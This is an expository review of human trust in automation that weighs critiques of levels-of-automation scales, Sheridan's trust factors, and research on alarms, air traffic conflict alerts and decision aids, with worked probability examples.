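The levels are numbered 1 to 10, but the steps between them differ in kind, so an average level of 5.5 would have no clear meaning. Going from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing, whereas going from level 8 to level 9 changes only who decides whether to report.

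Researchers can avoid assuming equal steps between levels by using only their order. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others did this by ranking the versions of automation in each study. But this requires an agreed order, which doesn't always exist. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists help with carrying out actions before help with decisions on the way from manual control to full automation. In that order, cruise control ranks below a route planner because it only maintains the speed the driver chooses. Ranking by the latest stage automated would put cruise control higher.

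Airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies ran into a similar difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several of these airlines concluded, after some experience, that the levels "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. A pilot who uses only the autopilot is not obviously using more or less automation than one who uses only the automatic throttle. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

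Assigning a device a single level can also hide differences in how it handles different cases. An email filter, for example, may delete some messages without telling the user and move others to a folder for the user to check. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises a more general version of this objection by Miller. Miller accepts that dividing automation into levels can reveal some causes of human performance but argues that it omits details designers need.

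Other critics object that levels describe how work is divided between a person and a machine but explain little about how the two work together. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance in research on levels when planning highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. Kaber also reports Naikar's objection that the scales describe who does each task but not who could do it, which matters when people and machines exchange tasks as conditions change.

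Scales can also leave out devices that combine high authority with relative simplicity. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition of the car industry's six-level standard excludes automatic emergency braking, although it covers other systems that control a car's speed. Emergency braking briefly takes over from the driver and has a narrow purpose. A researcher who chose systems to study from that standard could easily miss this combination.

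### How defenders reply

Much of this argument took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, where other researchers responded to an article by Kaber. He accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but proposed more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he also defended the existing scales as useful and as the best researchers could offer designers until someone found a replacement. They reply that a model that predicts poorly is not very useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it.

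Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the degree-of-automation model can answer some of the concerns about its use in design. In Kaber's summary, Wickens accepts that people's responses can change abruptly from one level to another and wants the model to account for this. That answers the objection about equal steps, but not the one about joint work. Endsley's reply, also in Kaber's summary, concedes more to the critics by keeping level as one variable in a larger model that includes interface design and how people interact with the automation.

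The defenders can also cite the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which describes considerable research showing that which part of a task a designer automates can affect people's workload, awareness of the situation and performance. Jamieson and Skraaning do not dispute that levels may predict such effects in simple work. They object that only four of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants who were not students, and that those four show little consistent effect in complex work. If they are right, the usefulness of the level scale depends on the complexity of the work.

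They also endorse the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, not just in degree. If he is right, it would be risky to extend any result, including one about trust, from a simple laboratory task to a power station. But four studies with different tasks and measures are too few to establish a difference in kind.

Sheridan is modest about what his scale can achieve. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his comments from the special issue, in which he writes that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

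Most of these objections concern using levels to design systems or predict performance. Researchers studying trust can instead use levels to record who chooses an action, whether the person can stop it and what the person learns about it. Recording these separately for each function avoids the false precision of a single number, and still lets researchers compare two machines that differ in authority but are equally hard to check.

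## The argument that the factors fit complex decision aids better

Keeping authority and complexity apart makes it possible to say why Sheridan's factors might explain more about a route planner than about a fuel warning light. The argument has five premises:

1. Trust guides people's reliance on automation when they cannot practically understand it completely.
2. Trust can guide reliance only if the user has a choice.
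3. Understandability, robustness and explication of intention matter only when a system's behaviour is hard to predict.
4. A simple device is predictable, so only its reliability, and perhaps its usefulness, affects whether people rely on it.
5. A decision aid is hard to check and its advice is optional, so all seven factors can affect whether people rely on it.

If all five are true, the factors fit complex decision aids better than simple devices.

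Lee and See supply the first premise, and remarks by other researchers support some of the rest. None of them sets out the whole argument, and no study seems to test all of it. The closest studies address only single steps. Williams, in *The role of complexity within intelligent decision aids on user reliance*, analysed more than 4,900 transactions from an organisation that uses such an aid, to see whether the complexity of the aid's software affects how much people rely on it. Because this study looks only at decision aids, it cannot show whether the factors fit simple devices less well.

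### Where trust guides reliance

Lee and See also limit the first premise to situations that call for adaptive behaviour that procedures cannot guide. If an airline requires pilots to use the autopilot at a certain height, they will use it whether or not they trust it. Lee and See note that trust also tends to matter less in stable organisations with clear procedures, because people have less uncertainty to resolve.

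They regard trust as partly a feeling, which can guide behaviour when a person has no rule to apply and can't work through the options. Someone who can easily check every option doesn't need this shortcut. But they present these as likely limits on the influence of trust and do not test them.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. It reports an experiment in which 17 active-duty military aviators handled several simulated flying tasks at once. They could use automation for four of the tasks, and it was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation, both measured by questionnaire, predicted how much they used it. They switched it on more often for fast-changing tasks, such as tracking, and were more likely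 to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high.

With only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. The result might even be consistent with the premise, if the aviators could judge the automation by watching it and so had little need for trust. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how well the aviators could predict what the automation would do.

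Other research shows a loose connection between trust and behaviour. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites experiments in which a change in an aid's accuracy did not produce a matching change in people's trust in it or dependence on it. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about where trust can affect behaviour than about where it always will. Chiou and Lee (2023) also suggest in *Trusting Automation* that increasingly capable automation requires a new framing of trust, so the 2004 account may suit the newest systems less well.

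### Whether the user has a choice

An experiment by Akash and colleagues illustrates why choice matters. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, any of which might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot that had surveyed the building recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant chose which to wear. Searching in heavy armour took about 7 seconds and carried no risk of injury. Light armour cut the search to 3 seconds, but participants who met gunmen needed another 20 seconds to recover.

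Let p be the participant's estimate of the chance that gunmen are inside. The expected time in light armour is 3 + 20p seconds, which is less than 7 only if p is below 0.2. If the robot reports that a building is empty, a participant who thinks such reports are wrong 10% of the time should wear light armour, and one who thinks they are wrong 30% of the time should wear heavy armour. If the experimenters had made everyone wear heavy armour, this difference in trust would not have affected what the participants wore.

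Users often keep some choice even when they cannot switch a machine off. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* distinguishes static automation, which is always present, from dynamic automation, which someone decides when to use. Trust still affects how much people depend on static automation, as do its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and their past experience with it. A small body of research suggests that the decision to use dynamic automation depends on a combination of trust and self-confidence, but not on accuracy or task difficulty.

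A user who has to use a machine can still decide how closely to watch it. Lee and See point out that people may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly. So trust can affect behaviour as long as the user has any decision left to make.

How people come to use automation may matter too. Ranes and colleagues found that whether aviators used the automation on their own initiative had a stronger effect on how long it stayed on than whether they accepted a prompt. Both kinds of decision were voluntary, so the experiment does not show what role trust plays when people have no choice.

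### When behaviour is hard to predict

Users gain little from information about what a system is doing if they can already predict it. In their study of automatic train routing, *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) remark that simpler automation may not need advanced feedback because operators may understand and predict it without prompts. They make this point in their review of earlier research, and their own study did not include a simple system for comparison.

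Even if the remark is correct, understanding may still matter for simple automation. Understanding is a poor predictor of reliance when almost every user has it, as with the fuel warning light.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80% of people who understand a device rely on it, compared with 40% of those who don't. If half of all users understand it, the correlation between understanding and reliance is about 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If 98% understand it, the correlation falls to about 0.14, although understanding affects each person's reliance as much as before.

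The correlation also falls when hardly anyone understands a system. Sheridan writes that it is essentially impossible to understand how the large neural networks used in deep learning reach their decisions. If only 2% of users understood such a system, the correlation in the example would be about 0.11. Understandability may therefore predict reliance best for moderately complex systems, which some users understand and others do not. That would be a problem for the argument, because the factor would fit the most complex decision aids about as badly as it fits a warning light. But users who cannot follow a network's calculations may still differ in how well they know when it is likely to fail, and this partial understanding could affect their reliance.

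Robustness is different because it concerns how well a system works when conditions change, and a predictable device can still work badly. For example, a fuel warning light may come on early on a steep hill because the petrol has shifted in the tank, but a driver who knows this can allow for it. Lee and See report similar findings from research on automatic controllers, where a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large, constant error, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. This suggests that robustness matters more when behaviour is hard to predict, which is a weaker claim than the premise makes.

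### A reactor shutdown and a coffee maker

Even if understandability, robustness and explication of intention all drop out for simple devices, four factors remain: reliability, usefulness, familiarity and dependence. Reducing the list to the first two means dropping both familiarity and dependence. One could drop familiarity on the grounds that people quickly get used to a simple device, so users differ little after the first few days. Dependence is harder to drop, because a driver whose fuel gauge is broken depends on the warning light much more than a driver whose gauge works, and will probably respond to it differently.

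Sheridan's best example of a device that needs only a short list of attributes is the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to stop the reaction when certain conditions occur. It rarely operates, but when it does, it must act instantly and without an operator. He concludes that its statistical reliability is critical and that the attributes that improve human interaction with it are essentially irrelevant.

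This example doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because the mechanism is predictable and leaves the operator no choice. Sheridan mentions its speed and the lack of human intervention but not its simplicity. An equally fast mechanism with baffling logic would leave the operator just as unable to respond. The example therefore supports the premise about choice at least as well as the premise about simple devices. A company deciding whether to buy the mechanism would still have a choice, and might want to understand how it works.

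Sheridan's other example is an espresso maker with poorly written instructions or labels. The buyer tries hard but cannot make it work, and returns it to the shop. Sheridan calls this a lack of understandability. He says buyers might also reject a machine because it looks gaudy or because they scald their fingers the first time they use it. Although an espresso maker has a simple purpose, its reliability does not explain any of these rejections.

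A defender of the argument could reply that the machine is complex for a buyer who cannot tell what its buttons do. This reply would be circular unless researchers measured complexity separately from returns, for example by asking new owners to predict what each button does before recording who returned the machine.

A more convincing reply is that the buyer needs to know how to operate the machine. Clearer labels could solve that problem without revealing how or why the machine acts, so it isn't strictly a problem of understandability. But this reply doesn't cover every simple device. A smoke alarm may chirp because its battery is low, and an owner who doesn't know why may take it down.

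Sheridan's conclusion conflicts with the argument. He writes that any attribute may become the most important "whatever the complexity or level of sophistication of the automation". His examples are hypothetical, so they cannot show how often understandability matters for simple devices. But they make it likely that it sometimes does, so the argument is easier to defend as a claim about what usually happens.

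### Why decision aids involve more of the factors

Users can usually reject a decision aid's advice, but they often cannot check it before they act. How easily they can check it depends partly on the aid's design. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares two industrial decision aids, a dashboard and a chat assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An earlier study by the same researchers suggested that the assistant takes less effort to use but may make the evidence behind its answers harder to inspect. The researchers did not predict which aid people would intend to rely on more, because the assistant's ease of use might increase reliance on it, while the difficulty of checking its answers might reduce that reliance.

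Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, studied two sources of trust in one experiment. Participants tried to improve the health of a simulated city's population by adding hospitals, housing and businesses. A decision aid gave them suggestions of high or low reliability. Some participants also saw the procedure behind the suggestions, as text or as a diagram. The aid's perceived reliability and the display of its procedure both affected participants' reported trust in the aid and their performance.

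This is evidence that information about a decision aid's methods can matter even when the aid is reliable. But Oduor measured reported trust, which may not match reliance, and did not compare the aid with a simple device. Visual explanations alone did not necessarily improve appropriate trust in the studies of clinical decision aids described in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. Users also needed explanations that suited the task, along with information about uncertainty and the aid's intended uses.

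Designers face a difficult decision when a system is complex and people are free to choose whether to rely on it. Lee and See point out that better performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, so a simpler but less capable system may be preferable in some circumstances.

Suppose a user working alone is right 70% of the time, a simple aid 80% and a complex aid 90%. If she always follows the simple aid, she is right 80% of the time. If she follows the complex aid in a fraction f of cases, independently of whether she or the aid is right, she is right (70 + 20f)% of the time. The complex aid therefore gives better results only if she follows it more than half the time. If she had to follow whichever aid she was given, f would be 1 and the complex aid would be better.

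Probably not all seven factors matter for every decision aid. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, participants could not check the robot's report before choosing their armour, but they found out whether it was right when they searched the building. After enough buildings, they could rely mainly on the robot's record. A driver who follows a route planner usually doesn't learn how long the other road would have taken. Factors other than the planner's record probably matter more for her because the advice is hard to check even afterwards.

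### Seven factors and four devices

The argument also applies to other automation that is optional and hard to predict, such as a complex automatic controller that the user can override. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes research on aircraft automation in which algorithms simple enough for users to understand helped calibrate trust. Operators also viewed automation very positively when its behaviour was familiar and consistent with their training.

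The table applies the tests of meaning, variation and prediction to one device from each corner of the grid. "Possible" means that a factor has meaning for the device and varies enough to matter, but its effect on reliance needs evidence. "Some evidence" means that research gives some support for that effect. The entries on meaning and variation are judgements about typical devices and users.

| Factor | Fuel warning light | Route planner | Reactor shutdown | Automatic train routing |
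|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Possible: some sensors are faulty | Some evidence: errors reduce reliance | Has meaning and varies between designs | Possible: faults can occur |
| Robustness | Little variation: it does one fixed task | Possible: planners cope differently with closed roads | Has meaning and varies: some designs may cope better with an earthquake | Possible: it copes less well with disruption |
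| Usefulness | Possible: drivers who watch the gauge gain little | Possible: it helps more on some journeys | Little variation: every operator needs it | Possible: it helps most in normal running |
| Understandability | Little variation: almost every driver understands it | Possible: drivers differ in what they know of its limits | Little variation: trained operators know what triggers it | Some evidence from signallers |
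| Explication of intention | No clear meaning: it has no next action | Possible: some planners show more of the route | Little variation: it acts at once under fixed conditions | Little variation: it does not announce its next route |
| Familiarity | Little variation: most drivers know it | Possible: some drivers are new to it | Little variation: few operators have seen it act | Possible: signallers differ in experience |
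| Dependence | Possible: it matters more if the gauge fails | Some evidence: errors matter less in an unfamiliar city | Little variation: no alternative is fast enough | Possible: manual control is harder in heavy traffic |

The evidence on route planners comes from an experiment that Lee and See describe. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See attribute the difference to drivers' greater confidence in their own ability in the familiar city. The result is also consistent with an effect of dependence, because a driver who knows the streets can navigate without the aid.

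For train routing, Balfe and colleagues found that understanding was the strongest of the trust dimensions they studied. Explication of intention does not vary among signallers, because the system never indicates which route it will set next. If a designer added this information to some workstations, it might well affect reliance.

Operators have no choice about relying on the reactor shutdown, so no factor can pass the test of prediction for them. The reactor column therefore covers only the tests of meaning and variation.

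All seven factors pass the tests of meaning and variation for the route planner, and six pass for train routing. Only three pass for the fuel warning light and two for the reactor shutdown. These totals follow complexity more closely than level of automation, because the two complex systems have similar totals despite differing greatly in their authority to act. But only three of the 28 entries are supported by evidence about reliance, and different examples could change the totals. Understandability, for instance, might pass the test of variation for a smoke alarm.

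### Whether people trust simple devices at all

People may rely on simple devices without trusting them. If so, the factors fit these devices badly because there is no trust to explain. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit goes further and limits trust to relations with people. Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, quotes her example of a bridge, which a person can rely on or have confidence in but, in her view, cannot trust.

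Adams defines confidence as a judgement about how likely a specific event is, based mainly on how often similar events have happened. An example is how sure someone is that two lines are parallel. Trust can draw on much more information, including emotions and beliefs about why someone behaved in a certain way, and it can go beyond the available evidence. Trust also requires the person to face risk, uncertainty and vulnerability. Adams adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that people who trust have recognised a risk and accepted it.

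A driver's attitude to a fuel warning light resembles confidence because it concerns one event and she can base it on the light's past performance. But she also risks being stranded, and risk is one of the conditions for trust. Adams allows for such mixed cases because she argues that trust can begin with observed behaviour and need little interpretation. Ullmann-Margalit limits trust to people, but Adams disagrees and considers trust in automation meaningful when it rests on more than simple probabilities.

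The objection therefore changes the argument's wording more than its substance. If past performance is enough for judging a warning light, reliability is the factor that matters, whether one calls the driver's attitude trust or confidence. A route planner's record in one city, by contrast, may be a poor guide to its performance in another, so it may help the driver to know how the planner chooses routes. Under Lee and See's definition, her attitudes toward the light and the planner are both trust if she is uncertain and has something to lose.

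Users of a simple device can also come to need more than confidence in it. If the warning light begins to flicker, the driver can no longer rely on its past performance to judge how much petrol is left. She has to decide whether the tank is nearly empty or the sensor is faulty, and knowing something about how the light works helps her do so.

People may also stop thinking about trust because a device has become ordinary. Oduor cites Parasuraman and Riley's observation that once a machine has completely and permanently taken over a function, people see it as an ordinary machine operation rather than automation. Passengers now use automatic lifts without much thought, although the control systems may be more complex than those that human operators used. A device that people seldom talk about trusting may therefore still be complex.

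This makes it hard to test the objection by observing behaviour alone. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) warns that a measure of reliance may capture only reliance, not trust, unless researchers consider the whole situation. Drivers who stop for petrol whenever the fuel light comes on may be acting from trust, confidence or habit. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask them what they thought would happen if they kept driving, and why they believed the warning.

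## Simple automation: alarms and alerts

An alarm signals that something may need attention and leaves the decision and any action to a person. Users can often find out within seconds whether it was right. If people's reliance on simple devices depends only on reliability, and perhaps usefulness, research on alarms should show it. Alarms are easier to study than a driver's fuel light because researchers can compare when an alarm went off with what the operator did next.

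### The Short-Term Conflict Alert

Since the mid-1990s, several European control centres have used the Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close. It entered service in the UK in March 1996 after extensive trials, and regular evaluations followed, including detailed surveys of controllers' opinions. Kelly and colleagues found no mention of trust in these evaluations, which cover whether controllers find the alert acceptable in daily work, how well it serves as a safety net, what training it requires and how to improve its display.

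In interviews for a European research project on future tools, a typical comment from controllers was that a tool "would never be trustworthy again" if it failed. Yet controllers accepted the conflict alert despite its errors. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to controllers knowing the alert's limits and seeing its benefit.

An unwanted alert can be a nuisance alert or a false alarm. A nuisance alert is technically correct but has no practical use, for example because an air traffic controller has already told one of the aircraft to turn. A false alarm is an alert for no apparent reason. A miss is silence when there should have been an alert. Even if engineers eliminated every false alarm and miss, controllers might still find the system distracting because of its nuisance alerts, so an alerting system can be reliable without being very useful.

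A nuisance alert usually takes the controller only a glance to check, but a miss can leave a dangerous conflict unnoticed. Kelly and colleagues describe a small air traffic simulation by Masalonis and others, in which participants trusted an aid less when it missed a conflict than when it gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed the difference to the more serious consequences of a miss.

Unwanted alerts are common in air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in facilities that handle traffic around airports. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace and judged 313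 false.

These figures are not directly comparable, because one study estimated nuisance alerts and the other counted false alarms. Friedman-Berg and colleagues also based their estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so it cannot be used to explain why controllers left some alerts unanswered.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

People can rely on an alarm by acting when it sounds or by staying passive while it is silent. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) attributes this distinction to Meyer, who called the first response "compliance" and the second "reliance". Both are reliance in the broader sense, because even a person who stays passive is depending on the alarm to detect problems.

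In principle, false alarms should weaken only people's response to warnings, and misses should weaken only their trust in the alarm's silence. If burnt toast often sets off a smoke alarm, its owner has reason to doubt the next warning but not to worry when the alarm is silent. If the alarm once failed to sound during a fire, the owner has less reason to feel safe when it is silent but should still take a warning seriously.

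Experiments only partly support the idea that false alarms and misses have separate effects. Schuler describes a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, in which participants flew simulated missions while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. The effects were largely separate. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared two alarms that were each right 60% of the time. One made only false alarms, and the other made only misses. Misses affected only how far participants relied on the alarm's silence, but false alarms affected both that and how they responded when the alarm sounded. Participants whose alarm gave false alarms also did worse at a separate tracking task than those with no alarm.

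The two alarms were equally reliable overall but affected people differently, so a single reliability score is not enough to predict how people will use an alarm. Researchers also need to know how often its warnings are true and how often there is no problem when it is silent.

Schuler's meta-analysis of experiments in which participants did two tasks at once supports using both measures. Participants more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were true, and more often left silences unchecked when a larger share of the silences were correct.

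Being able to check an alarm also affects how people respond to it. In experiments by Manzey and others in 2014, which Schuler also describes, participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When few alarms were true, participants ignored many of them if they could not check them, but far fewer if they could, although the alarms were no more accurate. The improvement persisted when checking took more effort, but participants ignored more alarms when their other task became harder.

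### When most alerts are false

An alert can detect nearly every danger and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate this with airport security, but the arithmetic also works for aircraft conflicts. Suppose that one in every 100 cases is a real conflict. The alert detects 95% of real conflicts and also sounds in 5% of the cases without one. In 10,000 cases, the results are:

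| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No conflict | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(conflict | alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Most alerts are false because cases without a conflict are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Detecting every conflict would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only about 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 49%. When the system gives no alert, it is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

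When 16% of alerts are real, checking every alert is worthwhile on average if the harm prevented by catching a real one is more than about six times the effort of a check. A possible collision easily meets this condition, so a controller should look at every alert unless she already has the situation under control.

Checking a minor equipment warning may not be worth the cost. Suppose each check costs one unit, checking a real warning prevents a loss of four units, and 16 of every 100 warnings are real. Checking all 100 costs 100 units and prevents a loss of 64, so an operator who cannot tell which are real does better to ignore them all. She may know exactly how often the warning is right, in which case her trust is well calibrated. Her failure to respond does not show that she has lost trust in it.

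Du and colleagues suggest that, leaving aside the serious consequences of missing a threat, a security officer needs to check only 16 bags for every 100 alarms. But the officer does not know which 16 bags contain threats. If he picked 16 at random, he would find only two or three of the threats on average.

Their own experiment shows that the way people learn about an alarm's accuracy affects how they use it. Sixty participants flew simulated drones while looking for threats in photographs, with help from an automatic detector. The researchers told one group how often the detector's alarms and silences were correct. They told another group what share of threats and of safe scenes it identified correctly, and a third group its overall accuracy.

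When the less reliable version of the detector stayed silent, it was correct 92% of the time. Participants who knew this relied on its silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with 38% for those who knew what shares of threats and safe scenes it identified. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the detector or in how often they acted on its alarms without checking. Better information about the detector therefore changed how often participants relied on its silence, without a clear change in trust.

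### Do people respond only to the alarm rate?

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, tested whether people notice the kinds of errors an alarm makes. Sixty students operated a simulated mine. They earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box. They could also switch to a hidden window to check a cart. They earned 100 minerals if they responded when the cart was full and lost 50 if they responded when it was not. A tone was supposed to sound when the cart was full.

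Each student worked with one of four versions of the alarm:

| Sounded when the cart was full | Sounded when it was not full |
|---|---|
| 91% | 15% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 67% | 3% |

Some of the four alarm versions sounded more readily than others, but all were about equally good at telling full carts from other carts. The researchers measured this ability with d′, a standard statistic equal to z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For the second version, d′ is 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32.

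Students responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between versions, so those whose alarm sounded more often checked the cart more often after an alarm. Students in every group also checked about equally often without an alarm, even though one version missed a third of the full carts. The researchers concluded that students paid attention to how often the alarm sounded and not to how well the automation worked.

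A simpler possible explanation is that the rewards made responding to every alarm a good strategy in every version. If a check took two seconds, a student gave up six minerals for a chance to earn 100, so checking was worthwhile as long as more than 6% of alarms were real, and in every version most were. A student who had noticed the false alarms would therefore have behaved in much the same way. Students also weren't told when the alarm missed a full cart, which made misses hard to learn about.

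The study did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether students trusted the four alarms equally. But Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learned the task from rewards, without storing explicit memories of the alarm's past performance. The model closely matched how often students checked after an alarm, so simple learning from rewards may be enough to explain the behaviour, at least in this task.

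### Alerts in real control rooms

Mistakes have more serious consequences for air traffic controllers than for students in a simulated mine, and checking an alert takes controllers' attention away from other aircraft. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. But where false alerts were more common, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late.

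Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests they were finding conflicts themselves and using the alert as a backup. The study therefore gives no sign that false alerts made controllers ignore real ones, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect.

A 2025 accident in Washington shows how hard it is to judge an alert's effect from the timing of a response. On 29 January, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, according to a presentation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026).

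*The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) states that an automated alert was audible in the controller's radio transmissions less than two seconds before he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. The timing suggests that he responded to the alert, but he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. He then told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner but did not give either crew the standard safety alert, which the investigators concluded could have led them to avoid the collision. He was handling 12 aircraft at the time, so his response does not show whether he trusted the automated alert.

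*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) reports that conflict alerts were common at the airport and that investigators were concerned about controllers becoming desensitised to them. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was, and the NTSB recommended that alerts reflect severity. This could make alerts more useful even if the numbers of false alarms and misses stayed the same.

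### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an alarm or other diagnostic aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each from −2 (clear harm) to 2 (clear benefit), and fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

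Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of a score based on statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies and gave this equation:

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is zero at a reliability of about 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the researchers could not have estimated a threshold. An earlier review, *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002), also found only a fairly weak link between an aid's reliability and its benefits and drawbacks. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average from a small set of experiments, and a poor minimum standard for alarms in general.

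People may not follow this performance threshold when deciding whether to use an aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts by Wickens and Colcombe, notes that people may continue to depend on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

Overall reliability can be especially misleading when the danger is rare. The alert in the base-rate example is right in 95% of cases, far above the threshold, but about 84% of its alerts are false. An alert that never sounded would be right in 99% of cases, even though it would miss every real danger.

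When Rein and colleagues assessed software that predicts aircraft conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, its measured reliability depended on whether they counted cases in which it was correctly silent. Reliability was above their confidence interval when they included a large set of these cases and below it when they left them all out.

### Which trust factors matter for alarms

Reliability and usefulness are separate qualities in an alarm, and both matter. Some technically correct alerts are nuisances that waste a controller's time, and an alarm that is often wrong can still be worth having if it occasionally prevents a collision.

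Knowing an alarm's limits, which is one part of understandability, also matters. This is harder to reconcile with the premise that only reliability and perhaps usefulness count for simple devices. The evidence from the conflict alert is an interpretation of controllers' opinions, but Du and colleagues' experiment supports it. People relied on the same detector differently depending on what they knew about its accuracy. Kelly and colleagues also describe experiments by Dzindolet and others in which students used an aid to identify friendly and enemy forces, and performed better when they knew the conditions in which it was likely to make mistakes.

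The other factors have less support. Explication of intention has little meaning for a device that only signals. Robustness, familiarity and dependence could affect how people use alarms, but none of these studies isolates their effects on reliance.

Knowledge of limits may matter for the conflict alert because some of its predictions are hard to judge. Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* provides some evidence that the difficulty of judging a signal affects which factors matter. They gave 41 students one second to look for a target in a radar image, then showed them a message giving a detection aid's confidence that a target was present. They described the aid to some students as advanced and to others as obsolete, although its accuracy was the same.

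The description made no significant difference when the images were clear. When they were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in about 16 of 24 trials, compared with 13 for the others. The level of automation was the same for clear and poor images, but the aid's advice was harder to check against a poor image. The aid's reputation therefore affected reliance when complexity was higher.

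## Decision aids: judging advice that is hard to check

A conflict alert draws a controller's attention to two aircraft, and the controller can often tell from the radar whether the alert was needed. A decision aid supplies an answer, such as a diagnosis or a route, and the user often has to act before finding out whether it is right. If Sheridan's factors fit complex decision aids better than simple devices, factors other than reliability should help predict whether people take this kind of advice.

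### Advice and the user's own view

Users of a decision aid often have their own answer, so they judge the advice partly by whether it matches. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* gives the example of a pharmacist who fills a bottle with pills, which an AI system then scans as an extra check. If the system identifies a different medicine from the one on the prescription, she has to work out whether she or the system is wrong. If she has used the wrong pills and the system identifies them as the right ones, she is falsely reassured and has no reason to look again.

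The system's agreement should reassure her less if it tends to make the same mistakes as she does. Suppose each of them is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no judgements. If their errors are independent, they agree in about 82 cases and are both wrong in only one of those. If the system makes exactly the same mistakes as she does, perhaps because two pills look alike, they agree every time and are wrong in 10 cases. The system is 90% reliable either way, so she also needs to know which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong to judge how much its agreement should reassure her.

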